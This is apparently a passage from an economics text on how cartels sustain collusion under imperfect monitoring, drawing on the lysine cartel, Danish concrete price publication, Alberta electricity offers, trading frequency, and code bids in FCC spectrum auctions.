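A high trigger price sets off price wars so often that the firms have little collusive profit left to protect. If the trigger price is low, cheating usually doesn't start a war, so wars have to be long to deter it. At a trigger price of 0.30, even a permanent war wouldn't deter firms with this δ from cheating.

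More noise makes collusion less profitable and eventually impossible. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.10, the firms can keep at most about 82% of the collusive gain, down from 99%. At 0.20, no trigger price works unless δ is at least about 0.99. These figures hold the collusive output fixed at 1/4, whereas *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981) lets firms choose it. They then produce more than the output that maximises joint profit, which makes cheating less tempting, and noisier demand never leads them to produce less.

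Green and Porter thought that their model fitted American rail freight in the 1880s. With parameters close to those that Porter estimated for the railways, the chance of a false alarm is 2.5% a week and a price war lasts ten weeks, so one starts about once a year. In the model, these price wars help sustain collusion, though regulators had often taken them as a sign that it was failing. Prices alone can't show which interpretation is right, since a cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming could produce much the same pattern.

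The scheme is also hard to coordinate without talking, because firms must all use the same trigger price and the same length of price war. Green and Porter considered a tacit version logically possible but found it more natural to assume an explicit agreement.

### Why figures for each firm matter

In the partnership example, separate results for each partner made joint punishments, which hurt everyone, unnecessary. Figures for individual firms can likewise let a cartel punish only the firm that cheated, which it can't identify from the market price alone.

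In many industrial markets, buyers negotiate prices privately and firms can compare only their sales. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) shows that the threat of a price war may then fail to sustain collusion. Suppose two firms start a war whenever either sells more than 70% of the total. A firm that cuts its price slightly is more likely to pass 70%, but its rival is less likely to, and the two changes cancel out. The chance of a war stays the same, so the threat does not deter small price cuts. If total demand does not depend on price and a small price change shifts sales only slightly, punishments that treat all firms alike cannot sustain any collusion, however patient the firms are.

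A draft of the same paper, *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales* (2004), covers the case in which all buyers go to the cheapest seller, or choose at random if prices are equal. Two sellers start a permanent price war if either ever makes every sale in a period. With two buyers, this happens by chance half the time, and collusion is impossible at any δ. With three buyers, it happens by chance a quarter of the time, and collusion requires a δ of at least 2/3. With ten buyers, it rarely happens by chance, and the required δ is close to 1/2, the threshold when prices are public. Stigler's point about large buyers therefore holds in this model.

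Firms can do much better if those that sell too much compensate those that sell too little. Suppose each of five firms pays 80 cents for every unit it sells, and the other four share the money equally. A firm that takes a sale from a rival pays 80 cents and loses the 20 cents it would have received if the rival had made the sale. It therefore sets its price as if each unit cost a dollar more to produce. If all five sell the same amount, the payments cancel out and the firms keep the higher price. Firms that are patient enough will pay what they owe, as the partners did.

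The lysine cartel used a version of this. In July 1992, the main producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, agreed to raise the price to $1.05 a pound by the end of September and to $1.20 by the end of December. Price targets alone did not hold well. The price collapsed in 1993, and the producers then agreed on a sales volume for each firm, as a US appeals court recounts in *United States v. Andreas* (2000).

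*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the members checked those volumes. Each company phoned or mailed its monthly sales to Kanji Mimoto of the Japanese producer Ajinomoto, who compiled them into a "scorecard" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A firm that had exceeded its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had fallen short.

Terrance Wilson of the American producer Archer Daniels Midland told a meeting in March 1994 that if he was sure of selling 67,000 tons that year, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for". The following January, a colleague reported sales of 68,334 tons.

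Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and the Korean producer Cheil said it had given the other members misleading figures. If everybody knows the size of the market, a false report is easy to notice because the reported sales don't add up to the total. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that firms can have reason to report truthfully even if total demand is uncertain, as long as it is not too volatile.

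Other cartels worked similarly. Harrington's *How Do Cartels Operate?* reviews about 20 European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2004 and finds that cartels monitored prices but relied more on sales. All of these firms talked to each other. Tacitly colluding firms cannot ask each other for such figures, but a public authority that published them would give the firms the same information more reliably.

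### Danish concrete

Denmark's competition authority unintentionally tested this question in the market for ready-mixed concrete. Sellers posted list prices but gave individual customers confidential discounts, typically of more than a quarter. In October 1993 the authority decided to publish the prices firms actually charged, hoping that builders would shop around.

The Danish competition authority collected invoices from 18 concrete plants in three regions. About once a quarter, it published each plant's list price, average price and the average of its five lowest prices for two common grades of concrete. The January figures appeared on 8 April 1994 and the April figures on 5 July.

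In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that average prices for these grades rose by 15% to 20% in less than a year, while general inflation was 1% to 2%. Around Aarhus, the four plants they examined most closely raised prices by 20% to 25% between April and July. At first, prices at these plants differed from their mean by as much as 30%. By the end of the period they differed by only 2% to 4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

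Albaek and colleagues considered several other explanations:

- **A building boom.** Construction did recover in 1994, and concrete production rose by almost 20%. But it was still below its level of 1991, and Aarhus had no unusually strong upturn of its own.
- **A shortage of capacity.** In 1987, when production was more than 50% higher than in 1994, the industry had used only about 41% of its production capacity and 62% of its delivery capacity. Albaek and colleagues knew of no large reduction since then.
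- **Higher costs.** Wages and energy prices barely changed, and the price of cement, the main raw material, fell.

The regional pattern also fits their explanation. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen and Northern Jutland than in Aarhus, where the authority's sample covered nearly the whole local market. The authority sampled only half the plants in Copenhagen, and the plants in Northern Jutland were so far apart that they may have had little competition to begin with.

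Albaek and colleagues had no prices from regions without publication, and none from before January 1994 because the authority refused them access to its earlier data. The average price of all concrete rose far less than the price of the two published grades, as one would expect if publication was the cause, but this also means that buyers of other grades may not have paid much more. We also cannot tell from the prices whether the sellers ever discussed them. Still, it is hard to think of a reason other than publication for two neighbouring producers in Aarhus to raise prices by 25% together within a few quarters. If they did so without talking, reaching an understanding was easier than the third view suggests, at least with so few sellers.

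The authority stopped publishing in December 1996. It conceded that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had gone up.

### Electricity offers in Alberta

Alberta's experience suggests that publishing figures without names is not a safe compromise. Power companies in this Canadian province compete in an hourly auction, and five large firms controlled most of the generating capacity. Each firm can divide a power station's output into up to seven blocks and offer each at a price between $0 and $999.99 per megawatt-hour. The system operator accepts the cheapest blocks first, and the last one it needs sets the market price.

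Until May 2017, the operator published every offer in its Historical Trading Report about ten minutes after each hour ended. The report left out the firms' names, which became public 60 days later.

In August 2013, Alberta's market monitor alleged that large firms were using the report to raise prices. It cited ten days between August 2011 and April 2013 when firms had allegedly "tagged" their offers with recognisable patterns. A firm could use a tag to show rivals that it meant to keep its price high, so they could raise theirs without fear that it would undercut them.

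*Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Lin, 2018) reports such patterns. On the first day of each month, TransCanada's prices ended in 6 cents, or in 6 cents plus a multiple of 9 cents. On the second day it started from 7 cents, and so on through a seven-day cycle. Of its offers above $100, 86.5% fit the pattern. A rival that attributed every such offer to TransCanada would have been right 82% to 87% of the time. The pattern began in May 2010 and ended in August 2013, the month the monitor went public.

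Another firm, Capital Power, offered a run of four or more blocks at prices exactly one dollar apart in about 10% of hours, and charged more in those hours. Most rivals would have found this pattern less reliable, since only about a third of the offers that fitted it came from Capital Power.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether firms acted on the report. A firm could not change its offer prices in the last two hours before delivery, so it could first respond to a rival's offer four hours after the hour that offer covered. After rivals made a large last-minute change to the amount of power they offered above $100, two firms were more likely to make such a change themselves four hours later. The probability rose by 2.5 percentage points for ATCO, from an average of 12.1%, and by 2.2 points for Capital Power, from an average of 6.2%. TransCanada showed no such response. The evidence that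 firms reacted differently to different rivals was weaker, and was statistically significant overall only for ATCO.

A firm that knows its rivals' offers can work out how far it can raise its own price before it loses sales, and can profit from this without any threat of retaliation, so none of this proves collusion. Alberta explicitly allows firms to use market power in this way. In *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas estimated the size of this effect by removing the price changes firms made after seeing the last report they could use, then recalculating the market price for every hour from 2010 to 2015. The average fell from $59.06 to $56.58, which suggests that the report accounted for $2.48, or 4.2%, of the average price.

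The regulator ended publication of the report after seeing an earlier version of these results. It accepted that the report had strengthened market power, but did not find that the report had helped firms coordinate on any particular occasion. Brown and colleagues object that calculations of this type assume firms would have made the same initial offers if they had known they could not respond to the report later.

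*Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown and Eckert, 2019) offers the best evidence of collusion. A firm pursuing only its own immediate profit should have made the offers that earned it the most, given what its rivals were doing. ATCO did this, but TransCanada and Capital Power did not. Capital Power could have raised its expected hourly profit by as much as 18.5% by charging less, and it gave up the most profit on days when it used its pricing pattern.

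Tacit collusion would explain this restraint, but there are more innocent explanations. Firms in England and Wales once behaved similarly, perhaps because high spot prices helped them negotiate better long-term contracts. The Alberta results are therefore evidence of collusion, but not proof. They show that removing names, as some auctioneers and securities exchanges also do, hides little if firms can identify themselves through the offers they choose.

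### What buyers gain from disclosure

Electricity buyers in Alberta had little use for a list of the previous hour's offers, but in other markets published prices help buyers find the cheapest seller. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, observe that consumer agencies tend to think about this benefit, while competition authorities worry about what sellers learn from the prices.

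A variant of the pricing game combines the two effects. Two sellers have a cost of 6, and buyers will pay up to 10. A share s of buyers compare prices, and the rest pick a seller at random. If both sellers charge 10, each earns 2. A seller that undercuts slightly wins all the buyers who compare and half of the others, and earns 2(1 + s). In the one-shot equilibrium, where sellers vary their prices at random, each earns 2(1 − s) on average, since it can always charge 10 and sell only to buyers who do not compare. The critical discount factor is

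(2(1 + s) − 2)/(2(1 + s) − 2(1 − s)) = 2s/4s = 1/2.

In this example, the share of informed buyers doesn't affect whether firms can sustain collusion. When more buyers compare prices, cheating becomes more tempting, but the price war that follows also becomes more severe, and the two effects cancel out.

Informed buyers benefit if the sellers are competing. The average price is then 6 + 4(1 − s), where s is the share of buyers who compare prices, so raising that share from 20% to 60% lowers the average price from 9.20 to 7.60. But disclosure can also help sellers collude if it lets them notice a rival's price cut sooner. If they took two periods to notice before disclosure, collusion required δ² to be at least 1/2, or a δ of about 0.71. If they notice after one period with disclosure, the threshold falls to 0.5, and sellers with a δ of 0.6 can start to collude. Disclosure is therefore most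 useful where sellers already see each other's prices and buyers do not.

Studies of petrol prices broadly fit this account. In 2012 Chile began requiring stations to post their prices on a government website, with the rule taking effect at different times in different areas. The economist Fernando Luco used these differences in timing to estimate that the rule raised stations' margins by roughly a tenth on average. Margins rose most where few people used the website to search for prices.

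Since 2013, Germany has required petrol stations to report every price change within minutes to a public authority, which passes the data to comparison apps. Felix Montag, Alina Sagimuldina and Christoph Winter compared German stations with French ones and found that the rule lowered margins. Ralf Dewenter, Ulrich Heimeshoff and Hendrik Lüth used average prices from a wider group of European countries and found that prices rose. The station-level comparison is probably more reliable, because national averages can hide many other differences between countries.

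If so, the outcome probably differed from Chile's partly because German sellers had less to learn. The German competition authority had reported in 2011 that the large chains already tracked each other's prices closely, so the new rule mainly gave information to drivers.

### When colluding firms prefer secrecy

Members of some cartels have hidden their individual figures from each other. Makers of isostatic graphite passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and a type of plastic sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals.

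Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain why colluding firms might hide their prices and sales from each other. Better information helps the firms detect cheating and adjust their prices to demand, but it also helps a cheater choose the best moment to cheat.

Suppose two firms have agreed to stay out of each other's home markets. In any period, each market is worth 1 or 3 with equal probability, so each firm earns 2 on average. A firm that invades its rival's market takes that market's profit once, and a price war then leaves both with nothing. If the firm can't tell what the rival's market is worth, invading gains it 2 on average and costs it 2 in every later period, so the agreement holds when δ is at least 1/2. If the firm can see when that market is worth 3, it can wait to invade until then and gain 3, so the agreement holds only when δ is at least 3/5.

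Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a more general version, in which past prices and sales reveal current demand. Their result requires that each firm can detect on its own when a rival sells in its market, and can set its price without knowing demand elsewhere. Several of the cartels that kept figures private had divided their markets in this way, although Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the statistical link between the two practices as weak.

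The finding is more an exception to Stigler's argument than a reversal of it. In other work, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that full transparency is best for colluding firms in repeated quantity competition with linear demand, the type of market in the quantity example. More precise information also cannot hurt colluding firms if they all see the same signal and their strategies depend only on public signals, because they could agree to ignore the extra detail. For an operator, publishing only totals is riskiest in markets where firms have divided up territories or customers.

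### Evidence that could settle the question

The cases so far do not isolate the effect of showing firms their rivals' prices and sales. Publication in Denmark and Chile informed buyers and rivals together, and the Alberta estimates depend on guesses about offers that firms never made. A better test would vary what rivals see while keeping buyers' information the same. For example, an operator could leave its public price-comparison site unchanged and send firms a detailed report on their rivals' sales only in randomly chosen regions. Researchers would need transaction prices from all the regions, starting well before the change. A competition authority might reasonably refuse to run this experiment, but it could run the reverse by withdrawing, region by region, a report that firms already receive.

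Average prices would still not distinguish tacit collusion from the individual use of market power that Olmstead and colleagues measured. The test is again how rivals respond to a price cut. If they respond in a way that lowers their own short-run profit, and do so faster or more accurately where they receive the report, the information is helping them punish the firm that cut its price.

Denmark's competition authority kept collecting prices from the two largest concrete producers for a time after it published its last figures. It may still have those prices, which could show whether the secret discounts came back.

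## Does slower or faster trading weaken collusion?

Less frequent trade should make collusion harder, because a seller that cuts its price has longer to profit before its rivals respond. This argument assumes rivals can see what each seller did. If they see only a noisy market price, faster trading can make collusion impossible.

### When rivals see everything

Let Δ be the time between rounds in years and r the yearly interest rate. With continuous compounding, the discount factor is

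δ = e^(−rΔ).

A scheme with critical discount factor δ* therefore holds as long as rounds are no more than ln(1/δ*)/r years apart.

At an interest rate of 10%, two firms that choose quantities and need a discount factor δ of at least 9/17 can collude if they meet at least about once every 6.4 years. Ten sellers that choose prices need a δ of at least 0.9, so they can collude if they meet at least about once a year. Moving from daily to monthly trade lowers δ only from 0.9997 to 0.992, so both groups can still collude.

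Slowing trade weakens collusion more where sellers enter and leave the market often. If a seller expects to stay for one more year on average, it discounts future profits at about 110% a year instead of 10%. Ten such sellers can collude only if they compete for sales at least every five weeks, so quarterly purchasing would stop them. For established firms, slowing trade alone is not a practical remedy.

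Experiments support the idea that speed helps players cooperate when they see each other's actions. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea had people play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. When players could change their action almost continuously, the median cooperation rate reached 90%. When they could change it only once, cooperation was close to zero.

### Good news and bad news

Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991 that faster interaction can make cooperation harder to sustain when players see only imperfect signals. The result depends on whether the signals are good or bad news about cooperation.

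In the quantity game with two output levels, a price war starts each period with probability f if no firm cheats and c if one does, and it lasts L discounted periods. Cheating does not pay if L(c − 2f) ≥ 1, so collusion requires that cheating more than double the chance of a war. If the war is just long enough to deter cheating, the firms keep a share 1 − f/(c − f) of the gain from collusion.

Suppose the firms' only information comes from a trade newspaper, which reports a glut once a year on average if both firms hold back output and three times a year if one cheats. A report is bad news because it suggests cheating, so the firms respond with a price war. If they set output daily, cheating triples the daily chance of a war from 1/365 to 3/365, and they keep half of the collusive gain. If they set output hourly, both chances shrink in the same proportion, and the firms still keep about half.

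Now suppose the newspaper reports only shortages, on average three times a year if both firms hold back and once a year if one cheats. The firms must then treat a lack of reports as the sign of cheating. With yearly decisions this works well, because the chance of a year without a report is 5% if both hold back and 37% if one cheats. The firms keep 84% of the collusive gain. With daily decisions, the chance of a day without a report is 99.2% if both hold back and 99.7% if one cheats. Any test based on a single day would start price wars almost as often when nobody cheats as when one firm does, so collusion fails. Greater patience does not help, at least if every punishment hurts both firms equally.

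### A noisy price that moves continuously

A market price usually fluctuates all the time instead of arriving as occasional news. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, study two firms that sell the same good and see only its price. They prove that collusion becomes impossible under three conditions:

- new, noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events;
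- the firms can change their output quickly in response;
- the price depends on total output, so it does not show which firm produced more.

As the time between decisions approaches zero, the most the firms can earn in equilibrium falls to the one-shot equilibrium profit.

In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's example, the quantity game has a price of 1 − Q plus noise and an interest rate of 10%. The average price over a year has a standard deviation of 0.03. Over a single day, random movements have less time to cancel out, and the standard deviation is 0.57, more than the monopoly price of 0.50. Firms that change output 100 times a year can earn at most 1.5% more than in the one-shot equilibrium, compared with 12.5% more under full collusion.

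With two output levels and the same noise and interest rate as before, the best scheme that treats both firms alike produces these results.

| Time between decisions | δ | Share of the collusive gain that firms keep |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 0.50 | None |
| 1 year | 0.90 | Over 99% |
| 1 month | 0.992 | 90% |
| 1 week | 0.998 | 56% |
| Half a week | 0.999 | None |

Firms that meet every seven years are too impatient to collude, while those that meet twice a week are patient enough but have so little information for each decision that they would start too many price wars by mistake.

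### Why less frequent decisions can help the firms

Firms that decide every two weeks gain twice as much from cheating as firms that decide every week, because their rivals take longer to respond. The firms also have two weeks of prices to examine, rather than one, before they decide whether to start a price war.

The two-week firms could apply the weekly test to each week separately and deter cheating about as well as before. But they can do better by testing the average price over both weeks, which deters the same cheating with fewer false alarms. One very low price followed by a high one is probably bad luck, whereas two fairly low prices are more suspicious.

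The weekly firms might try to copy this by agreeing to ignore the first week's price until the second week is over. The agreement fails because both firms see the first price and can act on it. If it was high, a war is unlikely and each firm can safely produce more. If it was low, each has a reason to cut output to avoid a war. Each firm also expects its rival to bear part of the cost of that cut, so it produces more in the first week. Either firm would benefit if it alone could react, but the scheme collapses when both can.

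When firms make decisions very frequently, the losses from false alarms exceed the gains from collusion. A firm that cheats for one period gains an amount proportional to the period's length, Δ, so the test must make punishment more likely when a firm cheats, by an amount also proportional to Δ. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that the chance of a false alarm then shrinks only about as fast as the square root of Δ. If the period becomes 100 times shorter, the profit from colluding for one period falls to a hundredth of its previous level, but the chance of a mistaken price war in that period falls only to about a tenth.

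Collusion can fail in this way even when anyone can see from the price whether the firms are colluding. In an extension of the model, each price depends on the one before, and the price level alone makes it obvious whether the firms have held back output for some time. Collusion can still fail because the firms need to deter cheating at every moment, and a firm that cheats for a moment barely moves the price.

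### Why payments between the firms do not help

Payments between firms can replace price wars when signals show which firm cheated, as in the partnership example. Such payments do not work here because both firms affect the price in the same way.

Suppose firm 1 pays firm 2 more when the price is low. If firm 1 produces slightly too much, the price tends to fall and firm 1 expects to pay an extra amount T. If firm 2 produces too much by the same amount, the price falls just as far and firm 2 expects to receive an extra T. Let g₁ and g₂ be what each firm gains immediately by overproducing. To deter both firms, the payment must satisfy

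T ≥ g₁ and −T ≥ g₂.

Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ g₁ + g₂. This cannot hold when total output is below the one-shot level, because g₁ + g₂ is then positive however the firms divide production. A payment that strengthens one firm's incentive not to cheat weakens the other's, so the firms can deter cheating only by destroying some of their joint profit.

Taking turns as a monopolist has the same problem. The idle firm is tempted to produce. The firms could discourage this by extending the monopolist's turn whenever the price is low, but the monopolist would then overproduce to push the price down and keep its turn.

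### Where the conditions fail

Firms can sustain some collusion at any speed if information arrives as sudden bad news, as in the example of the glut reports. Firms that cannot change output quickly can collect more evidence before they act. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that firms would choose an intermediate speed if each could see how quickly the other could react. If they chose in secret, each would make itself as fast as possible, which would destroy the collusion.

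The third condition fails if firms can see each other's individual sales. The lysine cartel had monthly sales figures for each firm, which also grouped the information into larger batches. Differences between products can also help firms collude, because a firm that expands output then lowers its own price more than its rival's. Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect small differences to help only a little.

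Limited capacity is a less obvious exception. Suppose neither firm can produce more than the monopoly output, and they take turns producing it. The firm whose turn it is cannot overproduce, so the firms can base payments on the price without tempting it to cheat. With cash payments, they can earn the full monopoly profit.

The impossibility result is therefore most relevant to markets for standard goods, such as some chemicals, where firms negotiate sales privately but see a common spot price. It does not apply to online platforms that display every seller's price.

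### Why this does not contradict the folk theorem

The folk theorem for noisy public signals holds the information per period fixed as the discount factor δ approaches 1. Shortening the period also raises δ, but it reduces the information per period. The theorem also requires that firms can tell from the signal who cheated, so that they can punish without price wars, but they can't tell that from the signal here.

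*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) measures how detectable a deviation is to firms by how much it changes the probability of each signal. The paper's result on monitoring precision depends on how large this measure is relative to 1 − δ.

In the example with two output levels, when Δ is small, the detectability of cheating is about 7.7Δ and 1 − δ is about 0.1Δ. Their ratio is therefore about 77 whether the firms decide daily or every second. Faster decisions make the firms more patient per period, but the firms also learn proportionally less about each other in each period.

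A lower interest rate raises this ratio. If the firms in the example decide twice a week, they can collude again once the yearly rate falls below about 7%. If they decide daily, the rate has to fall below about 0.001%. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that, for any fixed period length, the best equilibrium approaches full collusion as the interest rate approaches zero. But collusion disappears at any fixed interest rate above zero once the period is short enough.

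### Markets with many sellers

Sellers can also have too little information because there are too many of them to watch. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study N players whose individual results depend partly on chance. They measure information by channel capacity, C, the most that a public signal can reduce uncertainty about those results. For a signal with m possible values, C is at most the natural logarithm of m, or about 0.69 for a signal that can only be good or bad.

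If (1 − δ)N is much larger than C, players on average behave almost as they would in a single round. This holds for every Nash equilibrium, regardless of who sees the signal.

Suppose 10,000 sellers with a δ of 0.9 see one good-or-bad signal per period. Each seller's own result is also either good or bad, and each has at least a one-in-four chance whatever the seller does. Then (1 − δ)N is 1,000, while C is at most 0.69. Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula implies that collusion can last only if the average seller could gain no more than 10% of the range of possible profits by cheating. With a million sellers, the same limit applies even at a δ of 0.9989.

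The noise in individual results is essential, because without it a signal that showed whether anyone had cheated could deter cheating in a group of any size. When individual results are noisy, a single seller rarely determines whether the signal is good or bad.

If a platform publishes a separate rating for each seller, C grows with the number of sellers and the problem disappears. With random audits, in which the public sees each seller's result with probability C/N, patient sellers can also collude once (1 − δ)N log N is small compared with C. This result assumes that the gain from cheating stays bounded as the market grows, so it does not cover sellers that could each capture an ever larger market by undercutting.

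Price wars are far less effective in a large group because they punish everybody. The value of 1/(1 − δ) needed to sustain collusion by threatening a price war grows exponentially with the number of sellers. Quebec's federation of maple syrup producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members, instead monitors each member's sales. It can fine members who break the rules, impound their syrup and ultimately seize their farms.

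The comparison suggests that a market operator who publishes only totals protects buyers better when there are many sellers. The speed of trade matters less because, if information arrives at a steady rate, shorter periods reduce both C and 1 − δ by about the same proportion.

### A laboratory test

In *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) tested whether an intermediate speed is best for collusion. In 18 sessions of 16 people each at Tilburg University, participants played in pairs, and each chose to produce 3 or 4 units. The price was 12 minus the pair's total output, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1.3. Participants saw the price but not the other person's output.

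After a fixed cost of 16, each participant in a pair expected to earn 2 per period if both produced 3, and nothing if both produced 4. If only one produced 4, that participant expected to earn 4 and the other to lose 1. Participants could change output every one, two or three periods, depending on their group. After each block of periods, the game continued with a probability chosen to match an interest rate of 10% per period. Everyone played seven games, each with a new partner.

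In theory, collusion is an equilibrium only for people who decide every two periods. As before, the gain from cheating equals the gain from collusion, so the condition L(c − 2f) ≥ 1 still applies. If the price war is permanent, the condition becomes c − 2f ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. The table shows both sides of this inequality and how often people chose the collusive output.

| | Every period | Every 2 periods | Every 3 periods |
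|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the game continues (δ) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Value of c − 2f needed | 0.111 | 0.220 | 0.351 |
| Highest value possible | 0.104 | 0.225 | 0.323 |
| Collusive choices, no chat | 28% | 24% | 23% |
| Collusive choices, with chat | 70% | 74% | 66% |
| Periods of unbroken initial collusion, with chat | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.1 |

Without communication, collusion was rare and the small differences between speeds were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the study, *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012), found that collusion declined with experience at the fast and slow speeds but not at the middle one. But that version used only six sessions, and in the larger study collusion declined at all three speeds.

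In the other half of the sessions, partners could chat for two minutes before each game. Chatting roughly tripled the rate of collusion at every speed. Initial collusion lasted longest at the middle speed, as the theory predicts, but games at that speed also happened to last longer. After Bigoni and colleagues adjusted for this, the overall rate of collusion was 11 percentage points lower at the fast speed and 13 points lower at the slow speed than at the middle speed. Initial collusion no longer lasted significantly longer at the middle speed than at the fast speed.

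The chats suggest that people understood the problem of false alarms. At the fast speed, 18.5% of conversations included a promise or request not to react too quickly to a low price, compared with 4.8% at the slow speed. One participant wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me".

This is weak evidence about tacit collusion, since speed mattered only when people could talk. The lack of an effect without chat fits the view that reaching an understanding is the main obstacle. But the design could also explain it. The equilibrium condition fails by only 0.007 at the fast speed and holds by only 0.005 at the middle speed, so participants would have had to be extremely sensitive to their incentives to respond to the difference.

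### Batch auctions, repricing limits and reporting delays

A batch auction collects orders for a fixed interval and executes them together at one price. If traders can see each other's individual orders afterwards, short batches barely reduce δ, the weight traders put on future profits. At an interest rate of 10%, waiting one second lowers δ by about three billionths. If traders see only a noisy price, longer batches could help them collude by giving them more information before each decision. In the example with two output levels, firms that could not collude when they traded twice a week would keep 90% of the collusive gain if they traded monthly. A batch auction may still weaken collusion by changing what traders see or how they bid, but that effect would be separate from slower trade.

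Limits on repricing raise a different issue, because rivals can usually see posted prices exactly. Some places restrict how and when petrol stations may change their prices, and Tam's (2023) thesis describes the effect of transparency on these markets as unclear. Allowing one change a day leaves δ at about 0.9997, so it would not stop established stations from sustaining collusion. It could make collusion harder to start, since the first station to raise its price would have to keep it there all day instead of reversing the increase after an hour. However, a fixed time for price changes might help stations coordinate their increases.

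The effect of a reporting delay depends on what the report contains. If the report shows exactly what each firm did, a delay postpones retaliation, but a delay of 60 days lowers δ only to 0.984. If the report contains only a noisy market price, a delay can help the firms collude by making them wait for more evidence. Sannikov and Skrzypacz construct a scheme in which firms alternate between colluding and competing, and judge each period of collusion by its average price once the delayed figures arrive.

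They also find that an independent industry survey, published at regular intervals, can make collusion possible even when firms see prices continuously, because the firms can ignore the daily price and base their punishments on the survey. An operator that publishes only market-wide figures may therefore discourage collusion more by releasing them continuously than by saving them for a monthly report. Continuous release would instead help firms collude if they could also learn what each rival had sold, since they would no longer need to rely on the noisy price.

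A better experiment would vary decision speed and the type of information separately. Some groups would see each rival's output, while others would see only a noisy price. In theory, faster decisions should help the first groups collude and, beyond some point, make collusion harder for the second. The speeds would need to differ enough that the equilibrium conditions hold or fail by a wide margin, and half the groups should be unable to communicate. Bigoni and colleagues also suggest fixing decision speed and varying how often information arrives, which would test the advice about monthly reports more directly.

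An exchange or procurement agency could run a similar test by changing the interval between auctions for randomly chosen products, while keeping the total quantity for sale and the information published about each bidder the same. It would also have to track how rivals responded when a bidder cut its price. If collusion held up equally well at every interval, the exchange or agency could choose the interval for other reasons, such as the cost of running each auction.

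## Did changes to auction rules work?

After bidders in US spectrum auctions used their bids to warn each other off, the government restricted which bids they could place and later what information they could see. The changes stopped the crudest signals. They probably also reduced retaliation, but the evidence comes from comparing auctions that differed in many other ways.

### How the spectrum auctions worked

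The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, has auctioned licences to use radio frequencies since 1994. In its simultaneous ascending auction, all the licences are on sale at once and bidding takes place in rounds. The highest bid on each licence stands until somebody raises it, and the auction ends only when a round passes with no new bid on any licence.

This single auction had much in common with a repeated game. It could last hundreds of rounds, and after each one the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. A company that bid on a licence its rival wanted could expect the rival to retaliate in the next round by bidding up one of the company's licences. Retaliating cost the rival nothing if the company then outbid it. The auction also had no fixed last round, because any new bid kept every licence open.

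Bidders can have reason to share licences even without threats. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe an auction in which two bidders compete for two identical items and the price of both rises from zero. Each bidder values each item at some amount between 0 and 100. If both settle for one item at the start, a bidder whose value is 60 pays nothing and gains 60. If that bidder holds out for both items, it wins them only when its rival's value is below 60, and it pays that value for each. This happens 60% of the time and brings an average gain of 30 per item, so the bidder's expected gain is only 0.6 × 2 × 30 = 36.

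Real licences are not identical, so bidders also have to work out who gets which. Some of them used their bids to do this.

### Signals in the last three digits

US West and McLeod both wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which the FCC had numbered market 378. McLeod also held the highest bids on licences for Waterloo and Marshalltown in Iowa.

| Round | Rochester | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
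|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod $287,000 | McLeod $56,000 |
| 58 | McLeod $795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West $875,000 | US West $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod $963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West $1,059,000 | | US West $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod $69,000 |

US West's bids on the two Iowa licences ended in 378, the lot number for Rochester, so McLeod could tell why US West was outbidding it there. McLeod had to raise its bids by $71,000 in total to take back the two licences. It stopped bidding on Rochester, and US West won that licence.

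Bidders could retaliate without a code. NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the highest bid for more than 100 rounds. NextWave paid more to take Harrisburg back and left Canton to NorthCoast.

Both episodes come from the DEF auction, which ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered 1,479 licences in 493 local markets. Cramton and Schwartz searched its 23,157 bids for cases where a company had just been outbid on one licence and then bid against the same rival on another, in which it had shown no recent interest. They found 37 episodes, 23 of them with codes, and in 19 the company that retaliated soon won the licence it wanted.

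Only six of the 153 bidders started more than one episode, but those six won more than 40% of the spectrum, weighted by population. On the D and E blocks, which were open to all bidders, they paid an average of $2.52 per resident, while the other winners paid $4.34. On the F block, reserved for smaller companies, the two groups paid almost the same. Cramton and Schwartz adjusted for differences between markets and found that the six paid about 31% less on the D and E blocks and 16% less on the F block, though the F-block gap was less statistically certain.

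The licences that companies won just after retaliating were not especially cheap. Cramton and Schwartz put the lost revenue on these licences at $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. But companies retaliate over licences that rivals are also bidding for, which tend to be expensive. When rivals stay away for fear of retaliation, nobody needs to retaliate and the price stays low.

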